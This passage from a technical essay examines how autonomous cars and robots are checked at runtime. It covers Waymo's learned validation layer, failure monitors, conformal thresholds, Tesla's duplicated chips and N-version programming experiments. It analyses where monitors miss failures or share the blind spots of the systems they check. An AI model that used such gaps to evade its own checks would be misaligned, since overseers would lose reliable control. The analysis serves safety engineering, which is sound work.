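Waymo's published safety evidence concerns the whole system. Its latest analysis covers more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026, according to Fox News. A low crash rate over those miles isn't enough to work out how many crashes the validation layer prevented. In its two posts, Waymo doesn't report how often the layer rejects a path, how often it does so needlessly, or how many bad paths it accepts.

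The layer's independence is also unclear. Waymo calls it independent, but the 2025 post describes a single foundation model whose final stage produces both the car's paths and "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer depends on those signals, an error in the shared part of the model can affect both the path and its check. Another learned checker, the Critic, reviews driving in recordings and simulation. Waymo says that without the Critic the driving system would risk "grading its own homework", yet the company builds both from the same foundation model.

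The closed-lane incidents raise a further doubt about the validation layer. Waymo described the layer as part of its driving system in December 2025, so the layer was presumably running when cars drove between cones in April and May 2026. If so, it accepted those paths. The lanes were empty, so the paths broke no physical limit. They broke traffic law, but the layer could apply the law only if some part of the system had recognised that the lane was closed.

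### How a monitor notices that a model is out of its depth

Other learned monitors look for signs that the doer is in a situation it cannot handle. Robotics researchers have tested many of them on models that learn to move objects by imitating human demonstrations.

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately for the same task. Each network receives the same input, and a monitor measures how much their outputs differ. The networks agree where the training examples determine the answer, but their outputs may differ where examples are scarce because nothing forces them to agree. The monitor signals for help when the difference is too large but, unlike a voter, doesn't choose an answer.

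Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) describe two drawbacks of ensembles in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*. Developers must train, update and run every member, and separately trained networks often behave alike, so they can agree on a wrong answer.

A large spread can also be harmless. Suppose a model proposes 100 paths round an obstacle, half of them 2.5 metres to the left and half 2.5 metres to the right. The standard deviation is 2.5 metres. If the paths were scattered evenly between those two positions, it would be only 1.4 metres, although many would hit the obstacle. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore measure entropy instead. They sort the proposed movements into bins and calculate how evenly the movements fill them. With ten bins half a metre wide, the two clear choices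 give an entropy of 1 bit and the even scatter gives 3.3 bits, so the entropy is high only when the model has no clear plan.

Another kind of monitor detects unfamiliar inputs. Römer and colleagues build one from two networks. The first has random parameters that never change, and the second is trained to reproduce the first one's outputs on inputs from successful runs. The second network matches the first well on similar inputs and badly on new ones, and the size of the mismatch is the alarm score.

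Keller and colleagues compare each input directly with stored training examples, using the numbers by which the robot's model represents them internally. With a single stored example, their score is

u = 1 − k²/(1 + λ),

where k is the similarity between the input and the example, from 0 to 1, and λ is a small constant such as 0.001. An identical input scores 0.001, one with a similarity of one half scores 0.75, and a completely different one scores 1. In simulated household tasks this method did about as well as an ensemble of two models and was up to 50 times faster to compute. Separate scores for the camera images and the instruction also show which of them is unfamiliar. But a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs perfectly well, so an alarm based on unfamiliarity alone will often be needless. Römer and colleagues raise one only if the input is unfamiliar and the entropy is high, both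 over several steps.

### How a conformal threshold fixes the false-alarm rate

Conformal prediction is a method of choosing a threshold for an alarm score that limits the rate of false alarms, whatever the score measures. Suppose engineers record 19 successful runs, note the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the highest of these. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20. The chance that it ranks first, and so causes a false alarm, is therefore at most 1 in 20.

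In general, n recorded runs cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in n + 1. Römer and colleagues had ten successful runs for each of their two real-world tasks, so the lowest rate they could guarantee on those tasks was 1 in 11.

The guarantee covers only successful runs under familiar conditions. It does not cover missed failures, because the method uses no examples of failure. It also requires that the recorded runs and the new ones come from the same pool. A different city, a different season or a software release that changes the controller can break this condition. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, adds that training a controller to satisfy its checker also breaks the condition.

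### Checking a learned certificate during operation

A safety certificate is a function that proves a controller is safe by assigning a number to every state of the machine it controls. For the car approaching a stationary obstacle, one candidate is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. At 46 metres and 20 m/s this is 2.7 metres, and it becomes negative once the car can no longer stop in time.

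A barrier function, the usual certificate for safety, must be zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. Wherever it is zero or more, the controller must keep it from falling faster than a limit that shrinks to zero as the function approaches zero. The machine can then never enter an unsafe state.

For complicated machines, engineers can train a neural network to serve as the function. The network can't be used as proof until a separate program has verified that it meets the conditions, a step that Wan and colleagues found missing from the experiments with one such method. Verification takes a lot of computation because the number of states grows quickly with the number of quantities that describe the machine. With 100 grid points per quantity, a machine with six quantities has a trillion points to check, while checking a single path through those states takes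 only about 100.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) uses this difference to verify the certificate while the machine runs. At each step, a monitor calculates a region that contains every state the machine could reach in the near future. A verifier tests the conditions throughout that region, and if any fails, the monitor warns the system so that it can start a fail-safe response.

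The monitor also has to warn early enough for the fail-safe response to work. If it observes the machine every ε seconds and the response takes h seconds, each check has to cover the next 2ε + h seconds and finish in less than ε. The extra 2ε covers the time while this check and the next one are running. For example, a car braking from 20 m/s needs 3.8 seconds to stop, including the delay before its brakes act. If the monitor observes the car every 0.1 seconds, each check has to cover the next 4 seconds and finish in less than 0.1 seconds.

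Henzinger and colleagues tried the method on a satellite rendezvous task, where the monitor detected violations of the certificate with little extra computation. Their proof assumes that the monitor observes the machine's state correctly and that the calculated region contains the machine's future path. Known equations govern a satellite's motion, but no such equations exist for the pedestrians around a car. A bound wide enough to cover everything they might do in four seconds could make the monitor raise an alarm on most streets.

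### Misses and false alarms under changed conditions

Römer and colleagues tested their monitor on five tasks, including sorting blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair to a target. To provoke failures, they changed the size of the blocks, the position of the targets or the starting position of the rope and chair. The table shows average results over all five tasks, with familiar and changed conditions combined.

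| When the monitor raises an alarm | Type of threshold | Failures missed | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Varies over time, no guarantee | 9% | 35% |
| Both scores are high | Varies over time, conformal | 28% | 16% |
| Both scores are high | Constant, conformal | 41% | 13% |
| Either score is high | Constant, conformal | 7% | 57% |

The researchers averaged their results over nominal false-alarm limits from 1 to 10 per cent, a mean limit of 5.5 per cent. With conformal thresholds, the monitor that required both scores still raised false alarms in 13 and 16 per cent of successful runs. One likely reason is that many of those runs took place under changed conditions, which the conformal guarantee does not cover.

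*OGAM* (2026) reports better figures for a narrower change in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. All four models tested completed ten tasks with the original instructions, but rewording the instructions made some attempts fail. The monitor tracks which objects the model attends to and compares this with a successful reference run. It missed between 0 and 13 per cent of the failures and stopped 3 to 5 per cent of the successful runs. According to the paper, these observed rates do not establish a bound. In most of the failures the monitor did not catch, the robot attended to the right object but physically missed it.

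Combining monitors that look for different failures catches more of them but adds false alarms, as the last row of the table shows. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis, proposes one detector for movements that change inconsistently from moment to moment and another for a robot that keeps moving without getting anywhere. It also warns that accepting an alarm from either detector adds false alarms.

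For driving, Yu and colleagues tested their fixed rule on 5,300 paths from scenes in which the planner had failed a safety test. Even with true maps, the rule missed 37 per cent of the paths that left the drivable area and 21 per cent of those that caused a collision, partly because it checks only five points on the car against a grid of 0.4-metre squares. Its rejections were correct 99.5 per cent of the time for the drivable area and 93.1 per cent of the time for collisions.

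Researchers often summarise such results as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. *ReAP* (2026) uses this measure along with one that rewards early warnings. Balanced accuracy hides the number of false alarms, which matters most when failures are rare. The monitors in the first two rows of the table both have a balanced accuracy of 78 per cent. But if 1 run in 1,000 fails, the first raises about 350 false alarms per 1,000 runs and the second about 160, and each catches at most one real failure.

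### One false alarm in 100,000 checks

A car's checker has to reject good paths far less often than these robot monitors do. Suppose it tests a path ten times a second and wrongly rejects 1 good path in 100,000. It completes 100,000 checks in 10,000 seconds, so it intervenes needlessly about once every three hours. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have 14,400 needless interventions daily.

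Whether such a checker makes the car safer depends on what those interventions do. Suppose the main system makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and the checker catches nine out of ten. In that time, it intervenes needlessly 3,600 times and prevents 0.9 accidents on average. If more than 1 needless intervention in 4,000 causes an accident as bad as the ones prevented, the car is safer without the checker. Emergency stops on a motorway could plausibly cause accidents more often than that, while slight changes of path probably would not.

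Yu and colleagues tested a rule that raised an alarm in about a third of all scenes. An alarm only made the planner propose one more path, and the car kept the original unless the new one was clearly better. Across 12,146 scenes, this corrected a safety failure in 53 and introduced one in 9. The benchmark replays recorded traffic that does not react to the car, so it cannot show how other drivers would respond to the changed paths.

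Waiting for several rejections in a row also reduces false alarms. If successive checks erred independently, two wrong rejections in a row would occur about once in 30 years of driving. But checks a tenth of a second apart see almost the same scene, so a mistake in one will usually recur in the next, and the gain is much smaller. At 20 m/s, the car also travels another 2 metres for every extra check. However, Römer and colleagues found that adding up scores over recent steps greatly reduced false alarms compared with judging each step alone, and delayed detection only slightly.

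Conformal prediction offers little help in guaranteeing a false alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000 checks. Engineers would need at least 99,999 independent recorded checks, and the thousands recorded in a single drive are not independent of one another.

### Whether the checker shares the doer's blind spots

The main objection to a learned checker is that it may fail in the same scenes as the doer. The probability that a bad path reaches the actuators is the probability that the doer proposes one, multiplied by the probability that the checker then accepts it. Suppose the doer proposes a bad path in 1 scene out of 10,000. In tests with artificial bad paths, the checker accepts 1 in 100, which suggests that a bad path reaches the actuators in 1 scene in a million. But the doer's own bad paths come from scenes it has misread. If a checker with similar training misreads half of those scenes too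 and accepts the doer's paths, the rate is 1 scene in 20,000, which is 50 times higher than the tests suggested. Only experiments that run both networks on the same inputs can measure this overlap.

Checks that only compare one model's outputs with each other are especially vulnerable to errors those outputs share. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a monitor that tests whether a driving model's path matches the manoeuvre the model has described in words. It can detect a model that describes a stop and then drives on, but if the model has misread a closed lane as open, the description and the path will agree and the monitor will miss the error. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) notes that a validator for such high-level decisions may also misinterpret the scene or hallucinate.

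Training the doer to satisfy the checker also reduces what the checker adds. Yu and colleagues used their rule in training as well, so that the planner learned to prefer paths the rule approved. This improved the planner more than checks during driving had. But the retrained planner gained nothing measurable from the same checks, because it had already learned to avoid most of the failures they could catch. A checker's record with an earlier planner is therefore a poor guide to its value with a planner trained this way.

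Supporters of learned checkers reply that the two systems can use different inputs. Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, compared two monitors that predict when a driving model's path will differ greatly from the recorded one. The monitor that used the model's internal values ranked a random failure above a random success 86.8 per cent of the time. The one that used only the car's own motion, the navigation command and the planned path did so 92.4 per cent of the time. *ActProbe* (2026) likewise predicts robot failures from the commanded movements alone. On unfamiliar tasks it gave better early warnings than rival detectors, including *SAFE* (2025), which learns from a model's internal values.

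A checker therefore does not need access to the doer's internal values, which makes it easier to keep the two separate. But part of Advani's result may reflect speed, since a fast car covers more ground and can stray further from the recorded path. A checker that sees only the path also cannot tell a smooth, confident path into a closed lane from a safe one. To detect this error, it needs its own view of the road, preferably from sensors the doer does not use.

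The checker can also have a different objective. A planner that learns by imitating human drivers trains on few mistakes, while a checker can train on failures and learn to tell them from successes. This should help when the planner detects the hazard but responds badly. It helps less when neither network recognises the cones. Römer and colleagues note that failures are hard to collect because producing them endangers the robot and its surroundings.

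Engineers can build fixed constraints into the checker. In *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026), a fixed rule removes any proposed path that conflicts with a list of stated facts about the scene, such as one that crosses the stop line at a red light. The planner then chooses among the remaining paths. Zheng and colleagues recommend such independent checks wherever engineers can specify what is correct. They also want learned components to report "unknown" when their evidence is weak, instead of passing a guess to the rules as fact.

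A fixed constraint is only as reliable as its inputs. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the distance between the planned path and the edge of the drivable area differed by 0.5 metres on average between the predicted and true maps. The rule raised an alarm when that distance fell to 0.4 metres, so the average error was larger than the margin the rule was meant to protect.

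## The case for one learned system on duplicated hardware

A second model that checks the first uses computing power, interrupts good driving and may misread the same scenes. Some developers therefore put all their effort into one model and run it on two computers, which protects only against hardware failure. They rely on training and the model's driving record for the quality of its decisions.

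Tesla is the best-known company to take this position. Duplicated computers are common elsewhere, and Edmunds' *American Autonomy* describes them in Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system and Rivian's new R2. Tesla stands out because it rejected lidar, removed radar and ultrasonic sensors from its cars, and replaced its modular driving code with a single network.

### Tesla's reasons

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that extra kinds of sensor make a car less safe. If the radar detects an obstacle and the cameras do not, the car's software has to choose which reading to use, a problem he calls "sensor contention".

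This argument works when the second system is much less accurate than the main one. Suppose the main system misjudges 1 scene in 10,000 and the second misjudges 1 in 100, independently. In 10,000 scenes they disagree about 101 times, and the main system is right in about 100 of those cases. A car that followed the second system at every disagreement would make about 100 mistakes instead of 1, while a car that always followed the main system would gain nothing from having the second.

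The answer changes if the second system is better at one task. Suppose that in low sun the cameras miss 1 stationary obstacle in 50 and the lidar misses 1 in 1,000. When they disagree about a real obstacle in that light, the lidar is right about 95 per cent of the time. Sensor contention is therefore a weak objection to adding a sensor whose strengths are known, though it remains a strong objection to adding a second system that is worse at everything.

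Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, gives a different reason for using one network. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes him as saying that modular code was easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, a driver passing a cyclist weighs the cyclist's space against the risk of crossing the centre line. Programmers would have to put a number on each trade-off, whereas a network can learn them from human driving. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy contrasts Tesla's approach with competitors' systems, which separate perception, planning and control.

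Tesla makes the argument to regulators in *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which drives while a person watches the road. Tesla states that the network imitates good human driving and is "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". Among other things, it asks that the car be allowed to exceed the detected speed limit when surrounding traffic does. In 708 randomly selected European samples where the car did so, it stayed at or below the median speed of nearby traffic in 98 per cent of the high-speed cases. A fixed checker that enforced the limit would have rejected all 708. Whether keeping up with speeding traffic is acceptable is for regulators to decide, but the example shows how a simple rule can conflict with what a learned driver is designed to do.

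### From comparing to sharing the work, and back

Tesla presented its first self-designed driving computer, now called Hardware 3, at the Hot Chips conference in 2019. AnandTech's *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs* reports that the computer has two chips with separate power supplies. Each supply powers four of the eight cameras, whose fields of view overlap. Both chips receive data from all the cameras, and each works out a plan.

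The two chips could compare their outputs, and if one failed, the other could drive the car long enough to pull over. Tesla gave up this redundancy as its networks grew because it needed the processing power of both chips for driving, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla FSD Hardware 4.0 Revealed*. The next computer, Hardware 4 (also called AI4), restored it.

In February 2026 Tesla drew attention to this feature in a post on X, which BASENOR's *Tesla AI4 Chip Explained* dates to 20 February. TeslaMagz's *Tesla AI4 brings two parallel brains to self-driving and Optimus* repeats Tesla's claim that both chips run the same tasks, check each other's results in real time and can take over from each other. Both outlets write for Tesla owners, and Tesla is the only source for the claim.

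The pressure that ended the comparison on Hardware 3 remains. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla plans an AI4 Plus with 64 GB of memory instead of 32, and infers that Tesla's engineers find the present amount tight. If a future network needs more than one chip can supply, Tesla will again have to choose between a larger model and a spare computer. A Tesla patent describes a possible way to ease this tradeoff, using three or more processors, at least one of which can continue driving if another fails (Teslarati's *Tesla files Parallel Processing patent to reduce FSD hardware error risks*), though a patent does not show what the cars contain.

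Two chips on one board can still fail together if the board overheats or gets wet. They also share the steering and brakes. Edmunds reports that the Cybertruck has two steering motors, and says Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel, probably uses a similar system.

### A flipped bit

A particle of cosmic radiation can flip a bit in a stored number without damaging the chip, so the next calculation uses the wrong number. A chip with a manufacturing defect can also miscalculate occasionally, perhaps only at certain temperatures. When a wrong result passes on without an error message, engineers call it silent data corruption. Google and Meta have both reported finding processors in their servers that cause it.

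The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit changes. The common 32-bit format stores a number as a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a string of digits. Flipping the last digit of 0.5 gives 0.50000006, a difference no driver would notice. Flipping the top bit of its exponent gives about 1.7 × 10^38, and none of the other 31 possible flips has such an extreme effect. Many chips for cars use 8-bit whole numbers instead, where the worst flip changes a value by half the format's range.

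Researchers measure the danger by fault injection, deliberately flipping bits in a running network and counting how often its answer changes. They generally find that most flips have no effect on the answer. Many networks replace negative values with zero or keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, so a corrupted value often disappears at the next step. Other corrupted values make little difference because they are added to hundreds of other terms. The flips that change an answer are mostly in the few bits that set a number's size. Designers can limit their effect with little extra computation by capping every value at the largest one seen in training, which would reduce the enormous number above to something like 10.

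For the remaining faults, engineers repeat the calculation and compare the results. In lockstep, two processor cores execute the same instructions at the same time, or a few clock cycles apart, and a circuit compares every result. Lockstep catches a fault almost at once but needs twice the silicon. TeslaTap, an enthusiast site, lists one lockstep processor on each Tesla chip, along with two neural-network processors on Hardware 3 and three on Hardware 4. The network's arithmetic therefore probably relies on slower comparisons, between processors on one chip or between the two chips.

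A single processor can also run the network twice on the same image. This catches a temporary bit flip, but a broken circuit may make the same mistake both times, so it is better to do the second run on another processor. Running twice on one processor also takes longer. If a car needs a new plan every 100 milliseconds, a network that takes 60 milliseconds cannot run twice in time.

When two chips running the same network disagree, engineers have a reference for identifying the faulty one, because arithmetic determines the network's correct output for any given input. Each chip can process a stored test image whose correct output the engineers recorded in advance, and a chip that gets it wrong can shut itself down. If both pass, the fault was probably a temporary bit flip, and repeating the last calculation corrects the error.

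Duplicating the computer matters more as the model improves. Suppose the learned driver makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and a single computer dangerously corrupts its output once in a million hours. Removing every hardware fault cuts the total from 101 dangerous events per million hours to 100. If training reduces the model's mistakes to one in 10 million hours, removing the hardware faults cuts the total from 1.1 to 0.1. A company that expects its model to become very good therefore has good reason to duplicate the computer.

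### Why healthy copies can differ

Two identical networks given the same input should produce the same output, and sometimes do. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) ran small networks that recognise handwritten digits on the same image 10,000 times and got the same result every time. They didn't test an identical pair, since only random hardware errors could have made the two networks differ.

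Large networks on parallel hardware are less predictable because rounding depends on the order of addition. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A parallel processor may add partial results in whatever order they arrive, so two healthy chips can get different sums from the same numbers. 32-bit floating-point numbers keep about seven digits, so each difference is tiny. Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem because the order of addition doesn't affect an exact sum.

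Timing causes larger differences. If one chip misses a camera frame that the other receives, they process different images. Designers therefore have to make both chips use the same frames and keep their internal states matched.

Engineers can set the tolerance by replaying recorded drives on two healthy computers and choosing a value somewhat above the largest difference between their outputs. They then inject faults to check that the harmful ones cause differences above the tolerance. For instance, if healthy copies never differ by more than 0.001 degrees of steering, a tolerance of 0.01 degrees leaves a wide margin and still catches the half-degree error that a comparison of unlike channels could miss.

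Tolerances fail when the outputs being compared are choices, as they did for the correct programs near a threshold. Suppose rounding shifts a network's scores by one part in a million, and the gap between its scores for "pass left" and "pass right" is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The copies would then choose opposite sides about once in a million decisions, or once in 28 hours at ten decisions a second. Comparing the scores instead of the choices avoids these false alarms, because 0.5000001 and 0.4999999 are well within tolerance. One chip can then make the choice and send it to the other.

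### The same image, the same mistake

Identical copies of a learned system tend to make the same misjudgement, as Waymo's cars did at the closed lanes, so their agreement is evidence that the chips are working but doesn't show that the system has judged the road correctly.

In Tesla's European tests, FSD passed 98.9 per cent of 6,974 roundabout tests and failed about 77. Tesla classed no event in these tests as safety-critical. A second chip with the same cameras would have failed the same tests. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) shows that on 9 October the agency opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three video links, and the record lists no crashes. If the allegation is true, duplicated computers would not have slowed the cars either, but a fixed speed rule might have, provided that the car knew it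 was in a school zone.

Shared cameras also limit the benefit of a second chip, because both chips receive the same images. According to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, Musk has written that the cameras have trouble identifying small animals on dark roads.

Giving the copies slightly different images might expose some errors. Doran and Reif took 11 images of the digit 8 that their network had misread and rotated each one in steps of one degree. The network recognised each image at some angles, and 10 of the 11 at around 340 degrees. Small rotations usually made no difference to images it had read correctly, so a changed answer could serve as a warning. But a result from 11 handwritten digits may not hold for road images, and a car would still need a rule for what to do after the warning.

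### The critics and Tesla's reply

Critics accept duplicated computers but object to the lack of other safeguards. Edmunds notes that cameras cope badly with direct sun and judge depth and speed less reliably than other sensors, and that adding cameras doesn't help if none of them can interpret the scene. One of the chief executives of Waymo, which competes with Tesla, thinks a car with a single type of sensor may never become safer than a human driver, or may take very long to do so, according to *Waymo's co-ceo presents on AI driving*, a forum summary of his talk. He also considers a pure black-box network weaker than one with built-in knowledge of physics, traffic rules and human behaviour.

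The talk also offers an answer to sensor contention. Waymo fuses the data from all its sensors into one view of the surroundings, so the network can learn when to rely on which sensor, without a separate rule for choosing between them. Mobileye's artificial example suggests that such training can fail to make good use of a sensor, but this doesn't make the sensor harmful.

*To Lidar or Not To Lidar*, by the safety engineer Koopman, treats lidar as one part of a larger trade-off among sensor cost, fleet size, operating area and the approach to machine learning. Tesla's reply to its critics relies on the same trade-off, arguing that cheap sensors allow a large fleet, which supplies rare examples for training. Tesla says its owners have driven 6.5 billion miles with FSD.

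Tesla can also point out that a second model may add little. Doran and Reif paired two versions of one network that differed in numerical precision. Alone, they were wrong on 0.42 and 0.39 per cent of images. Both gave the same wrong answer on 0.24 per cent and different answers on another 0.30 per cent, and a car would have to handle those disagreements. However, the two versions were trained on the same images, and a lidar channel would differ from a camera network much more than they differed from each other.

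### The driving record

Tesla's largest body of evidence comes from supervised cars. Its dossier reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions with FSD than in Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features on. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or road difficulty, and drivers may choose to use FSD where driving is easy. Tesla also writes that FSD should not be judged by its manoeuvres alone, because driver monitoring and the driver's ability to take over contribute to its safety. The driver of a supervised Tesla therefore acts as an unlike channel. The figures also imply that automatic emergency braking sometimes intervenes while FSD drives, although in a car without radar or lidar this function depends on the cameras too.

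Tesla is removing the driver from its robotaxis in stages. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with employees on board as safety monitors. By January 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes there, two of them with minor injuries (CBS News, *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*). The news site Electrek put the rate at one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers (Fortune, 2026). Some of these were contacts at 1 or 2 mph, which human drivers seldom report, so the comparison probably makes the robotaxis look worse than they were. At least two crashes happened while a remote operator was driving (Engadget, *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*), so they are not evidence against the network's driving, but they do show that Tesla relies partly on remote operators as a fallback.

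In July, Tesla claimed 380,000 miles without a safety monitor and without a "notable" incident, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Tesla's safety report put the total at 3.1 million such miles by 18 October, with no injuries, and estimated that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes. The injury count includes only crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact, according to Tesla Mag's article on the report, *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). In December, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that includes supervised driving.

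The Cybercab takes this approach furthest, because it has no controls that a passenger could use in an emergency. Fortune (2026) reported in September that federal regulators were examining how Tesla had certified the car.

Waymo lists about 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, nearly 90 times Tesla's October figure. It calculates that its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over that distance, a difference of 55 crashes. The result favours Waymo's approach, but its cars differ from Tesla's in their sensors, maps and operating areas as well as in having a validation layer, and the totals do not show how much each difference contributed.

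## Whether learned channels fail on the same inputs

Engineers who add a second learned channel expect it to fail on different inputs from the first. Mobileye and BMW use several channels for this reason, while Tesla's single network makes more sense if a second one would mostly repeat its mistakes. Researchers have tested this expectation since the 1980s, first on programs written by people and recently on neural networks and programs written by language models.

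### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In the best-known test, described in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), 27 students each wrote a program from the same specification. Nine were at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and the researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. It output the decision and the intermediate results behind it, 241 values in all, and a single wrong value counted as a failure.

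Every program first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already passed several million tests in an earlier experiment. They used this program as a reference channel to identify which of the others were wrong on each input.

Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. On average, a program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times in the million inputs. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often, and on two inputs eight programs failed.

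Students at different universities still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but can give different answers when a computer rounds. Angles of 0.001 and 0.002 radians differ by a factor of two, but their cosines differ by less than two parts in a million. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another fail on 37 of the same inputs.

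Voting still helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where groups of three programs failed on about 4 inputs in 100,000, roughly 18 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about 1 input in a million, more than 600 times less often than a single program.

### The dispute over the students

Algirdas Avižienis, who co-wrote the taxonomy of faults and failures, had championed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles. He and several former students argued that the experiment measured only a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults before the tests. In their own experiment with six programs, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

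In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is a mistake, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and only the failures affect the vote. They found no test of independence in the UCLA papers. They also pointed to a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs and a development process close to UCLA's. Its team, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. In that experiment voting cut the failure rate from 6 in 1,000 to 2 in 10,000, a factor of 30.

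Mark Joseph, another critic, objected that a vote gives a wrong result only if the failing programs give similar wrong answers. If their answers differ, the voter finds no majority, which at least shows that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no output when it should has also failed. Joseph's distinction matters for a machine that can stop safely, but a fail-operational one needs an output, so it still needs a standby for when the voter finds no majority.

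The critics may have been right that a better process produces fewer shared failures, but nobody had compared two processes on the same problem. Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this problem, not that voting is useless. Their programs, at 327 to 1,004 lines, were small pieces of what a real system would contain.

### Difficulty as a shared cause

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how programs can fail together when the teams behind them have no contact at all. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on input x. If somebody picks two of these programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)², since one team's work has no effect on the other's. The probability that both fail on a random input is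 the average of this over all inputs, which equals

mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The mean of θ is the average failure probability of one program, so the first term on the right is the estimate that assumes independence. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is positive unless all inputs that can occur are equally hard. Real inputs differ in difficulty, so programs from separate teams should fail together more often than the estimate that assumes independence predicts.

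Two channels can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, as happened with the two reactor channels that had difficulty with the same demands. If 1 per cent of inputs each cause half of all versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures, two randomly chosen versions will both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 1 input in 400 overall. That is 100 times the independent estimate of 1 in 40,000.

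A vote among three such versions gains nothing, because two-out-of-three voting helps only where each channel fails less than half the time. If more than half of all versions fail on an input, voting makes the system more likely to fail on it, and adding versions increases that likelihood. Suppose that a tenth of all versions fail on 1 per cent of inputs, and six tenths fail on another 0.1 per cent. A single version then fails on 16 inputs in 10,000, and a vote of seven fails on about 7.4. A vote among a very large number of versions fails on 10, because the majority is wrong on every input in the 0.1 per cent group.

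The model describes the average over all the versions that teams might have written, so a particular pair may do better or worse. It also assumes that inputs arrive independently and at random from a fixed mix. Driving breaks that assumption, as when Waymo cars met the same roadworks on the same day, but a changing mix doesn't make hard scenes easier for the second channel.

### When different methods do better

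*Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the probability that one version of each kind fails on the same input is the mean of θ_A × θ_B. This equals the probability if the versions failed independently, plus the covariance of the two functions. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than independent versions would. Littlewood and Rushby's "possibly perfect" channel was designed to avoid this covariance term.

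In the example above, suppose method B finds a different 1 per cent of inputs hard. The two versions then never fail on the same input, although assuming independence would predict that both fail on 1 input in 40,000. If half of B's hard inputs are also hard for A, both fail on 1 input in 800, 50 times that estimate. Most of the benefit of using different methods therefore depends on avoiding even a partial overlap.

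A pair of channels built by different methods fails together no more often than the average for same-method pairs. The square of θ_A − θ_B cannot be negative, so θ_A × θ_B is never more than the average of θ_A² and θ_B². *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* therefore treats Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case.

The model also applies to learned channels, with θ as the proportion of networks from a given training process that would mishandle a scene. Two networks trained by the same process from different random starting values are two draws from one population, as two students were. A lidar network and a camera network come from different populations, and the question is how much their hard scenes overlap.

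### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the missile specification to coding agents, which are systems that use a language model to write and test software. They combined five agent systems and 23 models with three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 screening tests, and the researchers ran those programs on a million random inputs.

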